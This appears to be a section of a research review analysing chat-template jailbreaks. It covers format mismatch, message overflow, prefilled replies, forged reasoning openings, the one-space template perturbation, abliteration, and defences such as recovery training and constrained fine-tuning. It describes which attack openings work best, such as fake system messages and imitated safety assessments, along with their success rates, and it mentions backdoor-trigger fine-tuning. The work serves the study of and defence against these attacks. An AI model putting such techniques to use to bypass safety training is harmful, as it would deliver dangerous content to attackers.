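The Qwen3 result is puzzling because Qwen's own template uses ChatML's markers, so one of the two replacements must have been close to the normal format. Yet both had success rates above 37%. Perhaps a small departure from the exact template greatly affects this model, or perhaps something went wrong in the set-up.

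Shen and colleagues also tested the models on 1,140 multiple-choice questions. Llama-3's accuracy fell by 30% without a template, and by 28% and 11% with the two replacement templates. So with a replacement template, Llama-3 scored worse on the questions but still refused nearly all harmful requests. Part of the drop in accuracy may only mean that it gave its answers in an unexpected form.

### Writing past the end of the user's turn

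Message overflow worked on all eight of the original models, at least in one of its versions.

| Model | Request alone | "Sure, here is" | Opening that restates the request | Five generated openings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 5.6% / 3.7% | 98.5% / 89.4% | 90.4% / 88.5% | 98.8% / 95.2% |
| Mistral | 24.0% / 22.9% | 89.8% / 83.8% | 64.0% / 53.9% | 96.2% / 90.4% |
| Llama-2 | 0.4% / 0.0% | 46.0% / 36.4% | 32.5% / 20.8% | 51.0% / 31.3% |
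| Llama-3 | 1.1% / 0.0% | 92.1% / 84.2% | 98.3% / 93.5% | 100.0% / 94.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 9.6% / 6.3% | 51.7% / 51.0% | 30.2% / 58.1% | 65.2% / 66.0% |
| Gemini Pro | 10.2% / 2.1% | 70.2% / 83.5% | 69.2% / 83.1% | 95.0% / 91.0% |
| Claude 2.1 | 0.2% / 0.0% | 33.5% / 8.5% | 86.9% / 83.1% | 90.6% / 80.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.4% / 0.0% | 56.0% / 24.2% | 22.5% / 11.0% | 68.3% / 48.1% |

On all four open models, the words "Sure, here is" produced more harmful responses than removing the template did. Llama-3's rate rose from 0% to 84.2%. Llama-2 was the most resistant of the four, as it had been with the template removed.

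Judged by harm, a longer opening that named the topic did worse than the short one on five of the eight models. The longer opening raised the success rate from 8.5% to 83.1% on Claude 2.1 but lowered it from 24.2% to 11.0% on Claude 3 Opus. Jiang and colleagues don't explain this difference. The five generated openings usually did best, but they probably gave the attacker five chances at each request, so their rates aren't strictly comparable with the others.

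In some cells the second figure is larger than the first, as with GPT-3.5 and the longer opening. Replies that apologize and then give harmful content could explain part of this. If its input included the supplied opening as well as the reply, the classifier may also have marked some plain refusals as harmful because the opening introduced harmful instructions.

### What a ten-billion-fold increase means

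Jiang and colleagues also measured probabilities directly. For 50 requests, they took the first *n* tokens of a harmful answer, with *n* from 1 to 10, and compared how probable the model found them with and without the template:

*R*ₙ = *P*(*y*₁ … *y*ₙ | *x*′) / *P*(*y*₁ … *y*ₙ | *x*).

ChatBug reports that removing the template made the harmful answer about 10¹⁰ times as probable, with individual ratios ranging from 10⁶ to 10¹⁴.

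The words can still be unlikely after a ten-billion-fold increase in probability. If the intact template gives an opening a probability of 10⁻¹⁵, the increase takes it to 10⁻⁵, or one in 100,000. Starting values that small are realistic, since the paper's plot of absolute probabilities goes down to 10⁻²². But the ratio is for one exact wording, and a request has many possible harmful answers, so a model can comply often even if each one remains rare.

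An average of such ratios can also depend mostly on a few requests. If 49 of the 50 ratios were 10⁶ and one were 10¹², their arithmetic mean would be about 2 × 10¹⁰.

The measurement also doesn't show that missing markers favour harmful text in particular. When a safety-trained model receives a harmful request in its usual template, it puts nearly all its probability on the opening words of a refusal, so every other opening is extremely improbable. Once that preference weakens, the probability of a recipe or a line of nonsense may rise as much as that of a harmful answer. Measuring the same ratio for harmless text would settle this. Without that comparison, the finding that 50.0% of Llama-3's responses were judged harmful is better evidence of the danger than the ratio.

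A similar problem affects the plot for message overflow, in which the probability of the desired response rises as the attacker supplies more of its tokens, from none up to nine. If the plot gives the probability of the remaining tokens, which seems likely, then after *k* supplied tokens it shows

*P*(*y*ₖ₊₁ … *y*ₙ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₖ) = *P*(*y*₁ … *y*ₙ | *x*) / *P*(*y*₁ … *y*ₖ | *x*).

The denominator is at most 1 and can only shrink as *k* grows, so the result can never fall. The curve would rise for any model and any text, so only its steepness gives information about the attack.

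### Why only one closed model received a wrong template

A format mismatch requires control over the markers, and among the closed models only GPT-3.5 allowed it. Jiang and colleagues used the model through Microsoft's Azure service, and Shen and colleagues note that this service's interface let callers replace parts of the template. The interfaces for Claude and Gemini didn't allow this, but they did let callers supply the start of the reply, so the overflow tests could be run on both.

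The results are therefore missing because of how companies sold access to their models, and their absence doesn't show that Claude or Gemini would have resisted a missing template.

GPT-3.5 was very vulnerable. Without a template, 86.5% of its responses contained no refusal phrase and 76.9% were harmful. With Vicuna's template, the rates were 86.2% and 77.7%. So GPT-3.5, the only closed model that Jiang and colleagues could test this way, is another exception to their conclusion that safety training transfers between templates.

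### Combined with other jailbreaks

Jiang and colleagues also combined format attacks with three existing jailbreaks that reword the request, and tested the combinations on Llama-2, the most resistant of the open models overall. GCG appends a string of characters found by automated search. GPTFuzzer wraps the request in a prompt evolved through many rounds of automatic rewriting. ArtPrompt replaces the words most likely to trigger a refusal with pictures of those words made from typed characters.

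| Change to the request | Normal format | No template | "Sure, here is" | Opening that restates the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% / 0.0% | 17.1% / 12.7% | 46.0% / 36.4% | 32.5% / 20.8% |
| GCG | 41.5% / 32.9% | 55.4% / 51.2% | 78.7% / 68.3% | 76.9% / 68.3% |
| GPTFuzzer | 9.0% / 7.3% | 99.2% / 83.3% | 34.4% / 24.0% | 32.1% / 41.7% |
| ArtPrompt | 73.1% / 5.8% | 100.0% / 94.0% | 100.0% / 15.8% | 61.5% / 67.7% |

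Removing the template had the strongest effect when combined with GPTFuzzer's prompts. If the two attacks had worked independently, at least one would have avoided a refusal phrase in about 25% of cases (1 − 0.910 × 0.829), but the observed rate was 99.2%. An elaborate prompt evidently overcame almost all the refusals that Llama-2 still produced without its template. For GCG, the same calculation gives 52%, close to the observed 55.4%.

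Jiang and colleagues describe all of this as ChatBug boosting existing jailbreaks, which is true compared with using the jailbreak alone. But when the reply was made to start with "Sure, here is", GPTFuzzer's prompts did worse than the plain request (34.4% against 46.0%). An attacker who could write the start of the reply would have done better without GPTFuzzer's prompts.

ArtPrompt's success rate again depends heavily on the scoring method. In the normal format, 73.1% of Llama-2's responses contained no refusal phrases, but only 5.8% were harmful, presumably because the model often couldn't read the ASCII art.

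### Attempts to repair Vicuna

Jiang and colleagues tested three countermeasures on Vicuna, the open model with the highest average attack success rates. Self-Reminder surrounds the request with text telling the model to answer responsibly. SafeDecoding changes how the software picks the next token, using a second version of the model that specialises in refusing. Adversarial training fine-tunes the model on attacks paired with refusals.

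For training, ChatBug took 60% of the AdvBench requests, added versions with format mismatches and message overflows, and gave each a preset refusal as its answer. It kept the remaining requests for testing and trained one model for 5 epochs (complete passes through the data) and another for 20. It also ran MT-Bench, where a higher score means more helpful answers.

| Countermeasure | Request alone | No template | ChatML | "Sure, here is" | Opening that restates the request | MT-Bench |
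|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6% / 3.7% | 90.6% / 40.4% | 52.3% / 37.9% | 98.5% / 89.4% | 90.4% / 88.5% | 6.28 |
| Self-Reminder | 5.4% / 5.8% | 23.3% / 16.3% | 3.8% / 2.7% | 78.8% / 63.3% | 70.4% / 86.2% | 6.07 |
| SafeDecoding | 0.2% / 0.0% | 75.4% / 55.0% | 5.0% / 3.3% | 96.2% / 90.0% | 56.3% / 83.7% | 5.93 |
| Training, 5 epochs | 1.3% / 0.0% | 1.3% / 2.6% | 35.3% / 33.3% | 26.3% / 23.1% | 5.1% / 30.8% | 6.15 |
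| Training, 20 epochs | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 1.9% / 1.9% | 5.8% / 6.4% | 6.02 |

The reminder and SafeDecoding both worked against the ChatML attack, and the reminder also helped when the template was missing. Neither helped much against message overflow. With SafeDecoding and no template, the share of harmful responses rose from 40.4% to 55.0%, even though more responses contained a refusal phrase.

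Twenty epochs of training nearly eliminated all the attacks. But the training data contained the same two families of attack as the test, so the result doesn't show that Vicuna would refuse in a format it had never encountered. Protection against one wrong format didn't automatically extend to another. After 5 epochs, Vicuna refused almost every request without a template but still gave harmful responses to a third of the requests in ChatML.

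### Is there a trade-off with helpfulness?

The fall in MT-Bench score from 6.28 to 6.02 is weak evidence for Jiang and colleagues' conclusion that developers face a critical trade-off between safety and helpfulness.

The size of the fall is uncertain because an earlier version of the paper gave the undefended model a score of 6.70. The attack results and the defended models' scores were exactly the same in both versions. The baseline changed by 0.42 points between versions, more than the 0.26 points that the final version attributes to training. Both versions describe the undefended score as comparable to that of Llama-2-70B, a much larger model.

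The other countermeasures also don't show a simple trade-off between helpfulness and safety. Self-Reminder scored 6.07 and SafeDecoding 5.93, about the same as the model with 20 epochs of training, yet both left Vicuna vulnerable to message overflow.

The training method itself may explain the loss of helpfulness. Every answer in the data was a preset refusal, and the longer run went through these examples twenty times. Such narrow training could make a model less helpful even if resisting format attacks does not inherently do so.

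Jiang and colleagues tested this in an appendix by mixing in harmless examples from AlpacaEval, varying their proportion and the number of epochs. In one run, the mixture protected Vicuna against a missing template (0.6% by either measure) but not against message overflow. The share of responses without a refusal phrase was 73.1% with "Sure, here is" and 65.4% with the longer opening, and the model's MT-Bench score fell to 5.26. That model was less safe and less helpful than the one trained for 20 epochs on refusals alone.

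Another run scored 6.36, slightly above the undefended model. Jiang and colleagues report that the run with the best MT-Bench score also had the lowest attack success rates, which is the opposite of what a strict trade-off between safety and helpfulness would produce. The paper is inconsistent, though, about whether 80% of that run's training data was harmful or harmless. The runs suggest that the outcome depends heavily on the data mixture and the length of training. Jiang and colleagues leave the search for better settings to later work.

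Ackerman and Panickssery also mixed attacks with ordinary conversations when they trained Llama-3.1-8B to resist many-shot attacks, and its score on the same test fell by only 0.12 points. They used a different model and a different attack, so this doesn't prove that Vicuna could have resisted the attack and kept its score. But it does make Vicuna's score weaker evidence of a general trade-off.

Vicuna could also have lost more usefulness than MT-Bench measured. A model trained almost entirely to refuse may turn down innocent requests that merely sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer. MT-Bench consists of ordinary questions, so the 0.26-point drop in Vicuna's score wouldn't show whether it had started to do this.

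## Writing the first words of the model's reply

Llama-3 refused nearly every harmful request in the ChatBug experiments, but it gave harmful answers to 84% of them when its reply had to begin with "Sure, here is". An attacker who prefills a reply this way needs only access to the start of the model's turn, without clever wording or an invented conversation.

### How one token can carry the refusal

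The probability of a reply *y* to a request *x* is a product with one factor for each of the reply's *n* tokens:

*P*(*y* | *x*) = *p*(*y*₁ | *x*) · *p*(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) · … · *p*(*y*ₙ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₙ₋₁).

Safety training has to make forbidden replies improbable, and it can do so by shrinking any of these factors. For example, a bookshop's assistant might be forbidden to give away the ending of a novel. The table compares three models in this role, using invented numbers and assuming that every reply that gives away the ending begins with "Sure".

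| Model | Begins with "Sure" | Reveals the ending after "Sure" | Does both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 50% | 90% | 45% |
| Training changed only the first token | 0.01% | 90% | 0.009% |
| Training changed the whole reply | 1% | 0.9% | 0.009% |

Both trained models reveal the ending about once in 11,000 replies, so an ordinary test can't tell them apart. But an attacker who writes "Sure" removes the first factor from the product. The second model then reveals the ending 90% of the time, exactly as if it had no safety training, and the third reveals it 0.9% of the time.

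### What post-training changed, token by token

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue that real chat models resemble the second row. They call this shallow safety alignment, meaning that post-training changes the base model's predictions mainly over the first few tokens of the reply.

To measure the change, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities. At position *k* of a reply it is

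*D*ₖ = Σ *p*(*v*) log [*p*(*v*) / *q*(*v*)],

where the sum runs over every token *v* in the vocabulary. Here *p* is the chat model's prediction and *q* the base model's, and both models have received the request and the first *k* − 1 tokens of a harmful answer. The divergence is zero if the two predictions are identical. For the second model in the table it would be about 0.69 at the first token, if "I" is the only alternative to "Sure", and zero from then on.

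The requests were the 330 harmful instructions in HEx-PHI, and a jailbroken GPT-3.5 wrote the harmful answers. For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the chat model diverged from its base model much more over the first few tokens than over later ones.

Some of this decline might appear with any text, because two models tend to agree more as the preceding words narrow what can follow. A matching curve for harmless answers would show how much of the decline is specific to safety. Two tests of the models' behaviour are better evidence.

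In the first, Qi and colleagues prefilled the base models' responses with the beginning of a refusal. GPT-4, acting as judge, rated 68.6% of the Llama-2 base model's normal responses harmful, but only 2.1% of those prefilled with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma's base model, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Base models can evidently continue a refusal once it has begun, so safety training can succeed in ordinary tests by teaching them little more than how to begin one. The chat version of Llama-2 began 96.1% of its responses to these requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

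The second test started the chat models' replies with the first tokens of a harmful answer. Llama-2's rate of harmful responses rose from almost zero to 42.1% after five tokens, but only to 57.0% after 40. Llama-2 still did not give a harmful response in 43% of cases after 40 tokens, but that doesn't necessarily indicate deeper safety training, because even the base model gave harmful responses only 68.6% of the time without a supplied opening.

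Standard training methods do little to teach a model to refuse after its opening words. The refusals people write as training examples don't begin with part of a harmful answer. In reinforcement learning, which rewards a model based on its own responses, a model that already opens with a refusal almost never produces the harmful beginning that would be penalized.

The same weakness helps explain attacks in which the attacker writes none of the reply. GCG searches for a string to append to the request, usually one that makes the model likely to begin its reply with "Sure, here is". An attacker can also change the sampling settings and repeat the request until the model happens to start without a refusal.

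### Training a model to recover

If models fail because they never practise refusing after a bad start, developers can add that practice to training. Qi and colleagues built training examples from a harmful request *x*, a harmful answer *h* and a refusal *r*. The assistant's turn begins with the first *k* tokens of *h* and then switches abruptly to *r*. In the bookshop example, the assistant might write, "The murderer turns out to be I'm sorry, but I can't give away the ending."

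They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat to minimise

*L* = 0.2 · E[−log *p*(*r* | *x*, *h*₁ … *h*ₖ)] + 0.8 · E[−log *p*(*y*′ | *x*′)],

where E stands for an average over examples. The first term covers only the refusal, so the model doesn't learn to write the harmful beginning. Half the time *k* was zero, which gives an ordinary refusal, and otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100. The second term uses harmless requests *x*′ with the model's own earlier answers *y*′, to keep its normal behaviour in place. There were only 256 harmful examples.

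The table shows the share of responses judged harmful.

| Attack | Before | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling, 10 tokens | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| Prefilling, 20 tokens | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Altered sampling, HEx-PHI requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |
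| Altered sampling, MaliciousInstruct requests | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The divergence from the base model also rose at later positions, as intended. In a helpfulness test, judges preferred the model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%.

These results support the diagnosis, since training on harmful openings also weakened two attacks that don't use prefilling. The prefilling test was fairly easy because its openings were the same kind as in the training data, the first part of a harmful answer, and were no longer than the 100 tokens covered in training. Ackerman and Panickssery's defence against many-shot jailbreaking applies the same idea across turns, by training the model to refuse after a series of compliant replies.

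### Protecting the opening during later fine-tuning

Shallow safety is also easy to remove. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful questions with harmful answers, its rate of harmful responses rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six training steps. The model's predictions changed most at the first few tokens.

Their second remedy limits how far fine-tuning can move those tokens. It multiplies the usual training signal for the token at position *t* by a weight

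*w*ₜ = 2 / (1 + *e*^(−*β*ₜΔₜ)), with Δₜ = log *p*_original(*y*ₜ) − log *p*_new(*y*ₜ).

The weight starts at 1 because the new model starts out identical to the original. As fine-tuning makes a token more probable than it was in the original model, Δₜ becomes negative and the weight shrinks. A larger *β*ₜ makes it shrink faster. Qi and colleagues set *β*ₜ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Once a token is ten times as probable as it was in the original model, its weight is 0.02 in the second to fifth positions but 0.89 later in the reply. The model can keep learning the body of an answer while its opening stays almost fixed.

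The table shows the share of harmful responses after fine-tuning on different data.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama-2, normal | Llama-2, constrained | Gemma, normal | Gemma, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions with answers | 88.9% | 4.6% | 81.6% | 1.9% |
| Examples of total obedience | 79.5% | 8.1% | 83.6% | 9.1% |
| Harmful answers tied to a secret trigger (tested with the trigger) | 90.9% | 10.9% | 82.3% | 1.9% |
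| Harmless summaries of dialogues | 23.4% | 3.2% | 2.0% | 2.4% |

The last row shows that even innocent fine-tuning made Llama-2 less safe, and that the constraint prevented most of the damage. The constraint lowered performance on the summaries only slightly, but on school mathematics Llama-2 reached 37.4% accuracy with it and 41.7% without it. A company that fine-tunes models for its customers could use this method. It doesn't help against prefilling, which bypasses the protected tokens, or against someone who fine-tunes the weights with their own software.

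### Recent open-weight models

Llama-2 dates from 2023, and developers have known about prefilling for years. In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) of FAR.AI, a non-profit research institute, tested whether newer models resist prefilling. They covered 50 models from six developers, in the Llama 3 and 4, Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss, Kimi-K2 and GLM-4.7 families.

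They compared 23 kinds of opening. A version of Google's Gemma 3 with its refusals removed wrote most of the openings, with five variants of each kind for each request. The main test used ClearHarm, a set of 179 unambiguously harmful requests, many about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

Two models judged the responses. One graded how much a response would help the attacker, and the other only decided whether it was harmful. An attempt counted as a success if it scored at least 0.8 out of 1 with both judges. Neither judge received the opening, so an alarming opening couldn't by itself make a refusal look harmful.

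The best single kind of opening succeeded 74% of the time on GLM-4.7 and over 90% of the time on Kimi-K2-Thinking, DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss and the non-reasoning version of Qwen3-Next. The reasoning version of Qwen3-Next had the lowest rate, at about 32%. When an attacker could try every opening, the success rate approached 100% on nearly all models but was 75% on the reasoning version of Qwen3-Next.

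The second measure counts a request as a success if any of 115 attempts (23 × 5) works, so Struppek and colleagues also sent every request 115 times without an opening. In this control, DeepSeek-R1 gave a harmful answer to 83% of requests at least once, so prefilling could add little. Kimi-K2-Thinking and Qwen3-Next refused far more reliably, and most of the effect on them came from the opening.

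The success rate depended heavily on how the opening was worded. On average across six recent models, a general promise to help worked 19.6% of the time, and a promise that named the topic worked 47.1% of the time. Openings that imitated an internal system message worked best, at 73.7%, ahead of those that cited invented scholarly sources, at 67.5%. So a bare "Sure" is no longer a good test of whether a model resists prefilling. Reversed text and other openings that disrupted normal language mostly failed.

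Larger models were generally no safer than smaller ones in the same family. Among the reasoning versions of Qwen3 released in July 2025, the larger ones were more vulnerable.

Struppek and colleagues relied on automatic judges and didn't check whether the harmful answers were correct. Most of the requests also asked for general information that takes little reasoning to provide, so the success rates don't measure how useful a prefilled model would be for a difficult technical project.

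### Openings placed in the reasoning

An attacker can write the first words of either a reasoning model's reasoning or its answer. Struppek and colleagues mainly wrote the first words of the reasoning. Successful attacks on DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3, GLM-4.7 and Kimi-K2-Thinking usually produced the harmful material in the reasoning, and the model often then refused in its final answer. The researchers counted these cases as successes, which is reasonable for open-weight models because whoever runs the weights can also read the reasoning.

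The other option is to close the reasoning section immediately and write the start of the answer. This also worked well on several models, though the responses were often less detailed. The newer Qwen3 models mostly kept reasoning after the closing marker.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b behaved differently. When the attacker put the opening in its reasoning, at least one attempt succeeded on only 25% of the requests. The model typically explained why the request was not allowed and then refused. When the attacker instead left the reasoning section empty and wrote the start of the answer, that figure rose to at least 99%. Much of this model's resistance evidently depends on being able to reason about the request.

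Skipping the reasoning also made gpt-oss less capable. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, fell from 96.2% by 10 to 54 percentage points, depending on the opening. An attacker whose question requires reasoning would therefore get a less useful answer.

Struppek and colleagues found a way around this by imitating the model's reasoning. The model normally begins with a short assessment of whether the request is safe, so they wrote that assessment themselves, in the same style, and concluded that the request was safe. This worked on 92.2% of requests, matching the best opening with empty reasoning, and the harmful responses were longer. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell by only 4.8 points. On the reasoning version of Qwen3-Next, a similar imitation raised the success rate from about 32% to 54.8%, and to 83.8% when the attacker also cut the reasoning short.

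The attack resembles the forged reasoning that Ye and colleagues put in user messages, but here the forged text comes after the real marker for the model's reasoning. Even a model that identified its own reasoning perfectly by that marker would treat the forged text as its own reasoning.

*ShallowDefend* (2026), a newer proposal for repairing shallow safety, keeps the safety decision near the start of the response but replaces the opening refusal with a written assessment and an explicit decision that determines how the model continues. The difference between the trained and untrained models was then spread over the whole assessment and peaked near the decision. According to the paper, this removes the single point of attack. That may be true for users who can't write in the assistant's turn, but someone who can prefill could try to write the assessment and the decision as well, much as Struppek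 and colleagues did with gpt-oss.

### Training against many openings

Many different openings can succeed, and recovery training might teach a model to resist only the ones it has seen. *INSEP* (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a J.P. Morgan study mainly about attacks that edit a model's weights, includes a form of recovery training that addresses this problem. The researchers collected 86 agreeable openings, from plain phrases to headings, numbered steps and blocks of code. At each training step, they paired every harmful request with a random opening from this pool and trained the model to follow the opening with the refusal it would normally have given.

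The test used openings outside the pool. One version was an agreeable phrase followed by a colon and a line break, and the other turned the request into a heading. A classifier scored how far each response complied, from 0 to 1. The results are averages of these scores, so they aren't directly comparable with success rates.

Across eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, the average score under prefilling fell from 0.339 to 0.036. On Qwen2.5-7B, it fell from 0.101 to 0.022. Other parts of the method also affect refusals, and without the training on openings Qwen's score was 0.062, so that training accounted for about half of the improvement.

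Latent adversarial training, another defence in the comparison, had an even lower average of 0.003. But Brugere and colleagues found that it damaged some models. Llama-3.2-1B, for example, refused 86% of harmless requests after this training.

Because the test openings were separate from the training openings, this is better evidence than a test on familiar phrases. The two sets are still similar, since the pool already contained headings and agreeable phrases. Neither test version resembles the fake system messages, invented citations or forged safety assessments that worked best for Struppek and colleagues.

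### Anthropic's withdrawal of prefilling

Companies that run their own models can stop accepting prefilled replies. Anthropic did this after years of recommending them. Its *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* advised developers to prefill replies to skip introductory remarks, get output in a fixed format, or keep Claude in character during role-play.

Fixed formats were especially useful to programmers. Suppose a program needed a customer's name in JSON, a standard data format in which a record starts with a curly bracket. A friendly introduction before the record would have caused an error in the software that read it. The developer kept Claude from opening with one by writing the bracket as the first character of the reply.

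The withdrawal happened model by model:

- By October 2025, Anthropic did not support prefilling together with extended thinking, a mode in which Claude reasons before it answers.
- On 5 February 2026, Opus 4.6 became available without support for prefilling, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026).
- Sonnet 4.6 followed on 17 February. The *Model Migration Guide* warns developers that prefilled requests produce an error on both 4.6 models.
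- On 7 October 2026, Anthropic released Haiku 5.5 and warned that prefilled requests written for Haiku 4.5 can now produce an error.
- Sonnet 4.5, which belongs to the last generation that accepts prefilling, is due to retire on 30 November 2026.

The restriction also applied when another company served the model. In *FMAPI Anthropic endpoint rejects requests with trailing assistant message*, a Databricks customer, cormierjohn, reports that Opus 4.7 returned an error requiring the conversation to end with a user message.

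The release note for Opus 4.6 gives no reason for the change. Safety is an obvious possibility, but the reason could also be technical. Prefilling already conflicted with extended thinking, since writing the start of the answer interferes with a model that is supposed to reason first, and the same note recommends a newer thinking mode for Opus 4.6.

Developers who used prefilling to fix a response's format can instead use Anthropic's structured outputs, which guarantees that the response follows a format they specify. It left testing on 29 January 2026, a week before Opus 4.6 appeared. It is a poorer replacement for prefilling's other uses, because a developer who wants a particular tone or first sentence now has to ask for it, and the model may not comply exactly. In *Fixing the Claude 4.6 prefilling removal with one import change*, ProAndMax complained that there had been no transition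 period, and published a tool that turns a prefilled opening into an instruction to begin that way.

That tool illustrates the effect of the withdrawal, because an instruction lets the model choose its first token, so a model that would normally refuse can still do so. Attackers can also put half an answer in an earlier turn and ask the model to continue it, as in one version of Meng and colleagues' dialogue injection, but the model still starts the new reply itself.

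Anthropic's decision doesn't settle the matter for hosted models in general. Struppek and colleagues noted in February 2026 that several providers' interfaces supported prefilling.

### Why the same rule can't protect public weights

A check on incoming requests doesn't apply to someone who runs the weights on their own computer and writes the whole sequence, and the developer can't change that with a later update. That person can also leave out the filters that a hosted service applies to requests and responses.

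The developer's remaining option is to train the model to resist these attacks before releasing its weights. This can stop simple prefilling, as recovery training did on Llama-2, but an attacker can also change the weights. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning their recovery-trained model on harmful data still removed its refusals, though in several cases less completely than in the original model.

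Another alternative to prefilling is abliteration, an edit to the weights that suppresses the internal signal behind refusals. Struppek and colleagues tested models that others had abliterated, letting them answer each request five times without a prefilled opening. The abliterated gpt-oss-120b gave a harmful answer to 98.3% of requests, and the two versions of Qwen3-Next did so for 91.6% and 78.2%. Attacking the original models with all 23 kinds of opening had roughly the same success rates.

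The quality of the answers differed, however. When GPT-5.2 compared the most harmful responses from each method, it preferred those from the prefilled gpt-oss in 86.9% of cases, but for Qwen3-Next it preferred the altered models' responses in 85.8% and 92.2% of cases. Better resistance to prefilling would therefore deprive attackers of the method that produces better answers on gpt-oss, but on Qwen3-Next they could still get the better answers by altering the model.

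## Why safety training carries over to some formats and not others

Llama-3 lost about half of its refusals without a template but almost none with a foreign one. Qwen3 showed the opposite pattern. Much smaller changes to a template can also remove refusals, which helps show what the refusals depend on.

### One space at the end of the template

Lin, Brown and colleagues discovered through an error in another experiment that Vicuna-7B answered harmful requests when its template ended with an extra space (*Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment*, 2024). The space comes after the assistant's marker, where a prefilled opening would go, but it doesn't express agreement or anything else.

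They then sent 100 AdvBench requests to eight small open models. The table shows the share of responses without a refusal phrase.

| Model | Normal template | Space added at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 3% | 100% |
| Guanaco-7B | 36% | 100% |
| ChatGLM-6B | 8% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 21% | 58% |
| Falcon-7B | 73% | 84% |
| MPT-7B | 15% | 21% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 3% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0% | 0% |

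Larger versions behaved similarly. Vicuna-13B went from 1% to 72% and Guanaco-13B from 12% to 93%, while Llama-2-13B stayed at 0%.

Lin and colleagues count six of the eight models as affected. But Falcon complied with most requests even without the space, and MPT's increase of six requests in a hundred could be chance. The convincing cases are Vicuna, Guanaco, ChatGLM and Mistral. A manual check of 80 responses agreed with the script's verdict on 74 of them. The space also did little damage to the models' abilities, at least in Mistral, whose accuracy on school mathematics fell from 38.7% to 36.3%.

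The effect depended on where the space was. When Lin and colleagues put it at the start of Vicuna's template, before the user's message or directly after it, the rate stayed at 3%. Doubling the spaces between the template's parts also had no effect, and replacing them with line breaks lowered the rate to 1%. A user at a text box can't trigger the effect by typing a space after their message, because the assistant's marker still follows, but a developer who edits the template could add the space by mistake.

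### Why a space can prevent a refusal

Tokenizers usually merge a space with the word that follows it, so a space rarely gets its own token. Lin and colleagues ran 10,000 samples of web text through the models' tokenizers and found that the token after a lone space was most often a number. They propose that a model whose template ends in a space therefore predicts a number and starts a numbered list. In the bookshop example, the assistant would write "1." and then list the events that lead to the novel's ending.

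The models' first tokens fit this account. No model began a response with a number without the space, but many did once it was added, though neither of the two Llama models did. Numbered lists are also common in helpful answers. They appeared in about 27% of the responses in a collection of ChatGPT conversations with the refusals removed.

Lists can't be the whole explanation. Vicuna also stopped refusing when the template ended in a "g" (100%), a less-than sign (91%) or a hash sign (87%), though a colon had little effect (7%). There is no special reason for a number to follow the letter "g". Perhaps these endings share only the fact that refusals hardly ever follow them. Endings other than a space also produced more gibberish, so their rates overstate the number of harmful answers.

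A different opening doesn't guarantee compliance either. The space changed MPT's most likely next tokens about as thoroughly as Vicuna's, but MPT's rate barely rose. (The paper's text lists MPT among the models with the highest success rates, which its own results contradict.)

Llama-2 uses the same tokenizer as Vicuna and Guanaco, so the tokenizer alone can't explain its resistance. Lin and colleagues noticed that Llama-2 began every response with a lone space. If it had also done this during safety training, it would have learned to refuse after a space. To test this, they fine-tuned two copies of Vicuna on 1,000 examples from LIMA, a set of general instructions and answers, and put a space token in front of the examples for one copy. When the template ended in a space, that copy failed to refuse 23% of the time, while the other failed 99% of the time.

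The training consisted mostly of ordinary answers, so it probably didn't teach Vicuna much about what to refuse. Vicuna seems to have retained what it had learned earlier about that and to have needed training in starting a reply after a space. Other punctuation marks still jailbroke the retrained model, so the training didn't carry over to every format.

### Removing the template piece by piece

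In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) removed different parts of the template from three small chat models. They used 1,600 test cases based on HarmBench, five for each of 320 harmful requests. The table shows the share of responses that a classifier judged harmful. In the row with plain headings, the words "Instruction" and "Response" replace all the chat markers.

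| Format | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full template | 12.18% | 11.56% | 17.69% |
| No tokens for sequence and turn boundaries | 16.38% | 15.69% | 32.44% |
| No role markers | 22.31% | 17.81% | 48.75% |
| Plain headings | 35.44% | 17.75% | 33.94% |
| Request alone | 35.69% | 14.50% | 32.13% |

Llama's answers became more harmful as more of the template was removed. Gemma's rate of harmful answers to the bare request was only three points above its normal rate. Qwen gave more harmful answers without role markers than with no template at all.

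The study doesn't explain these differences, but one possible cause is that the Llama and Qwen templates include a system message and Gemma's doesn't. Sending the request alone therefore removed both instructions and markers for Llama and Qwen, but only markers for Gemma.

Qwen's result may also depend on how familiar the remaining text was. A bare request resembles text found all over the internet, but a conversation with turn boundaries and no speakers occurs almost nowhere, so Qwen had less similar text to draw on. Gemma's low rate for the bare request is ambiguous because the classifier would label a refusal and harmless rambling the same way, and the study doesn't separate the two.

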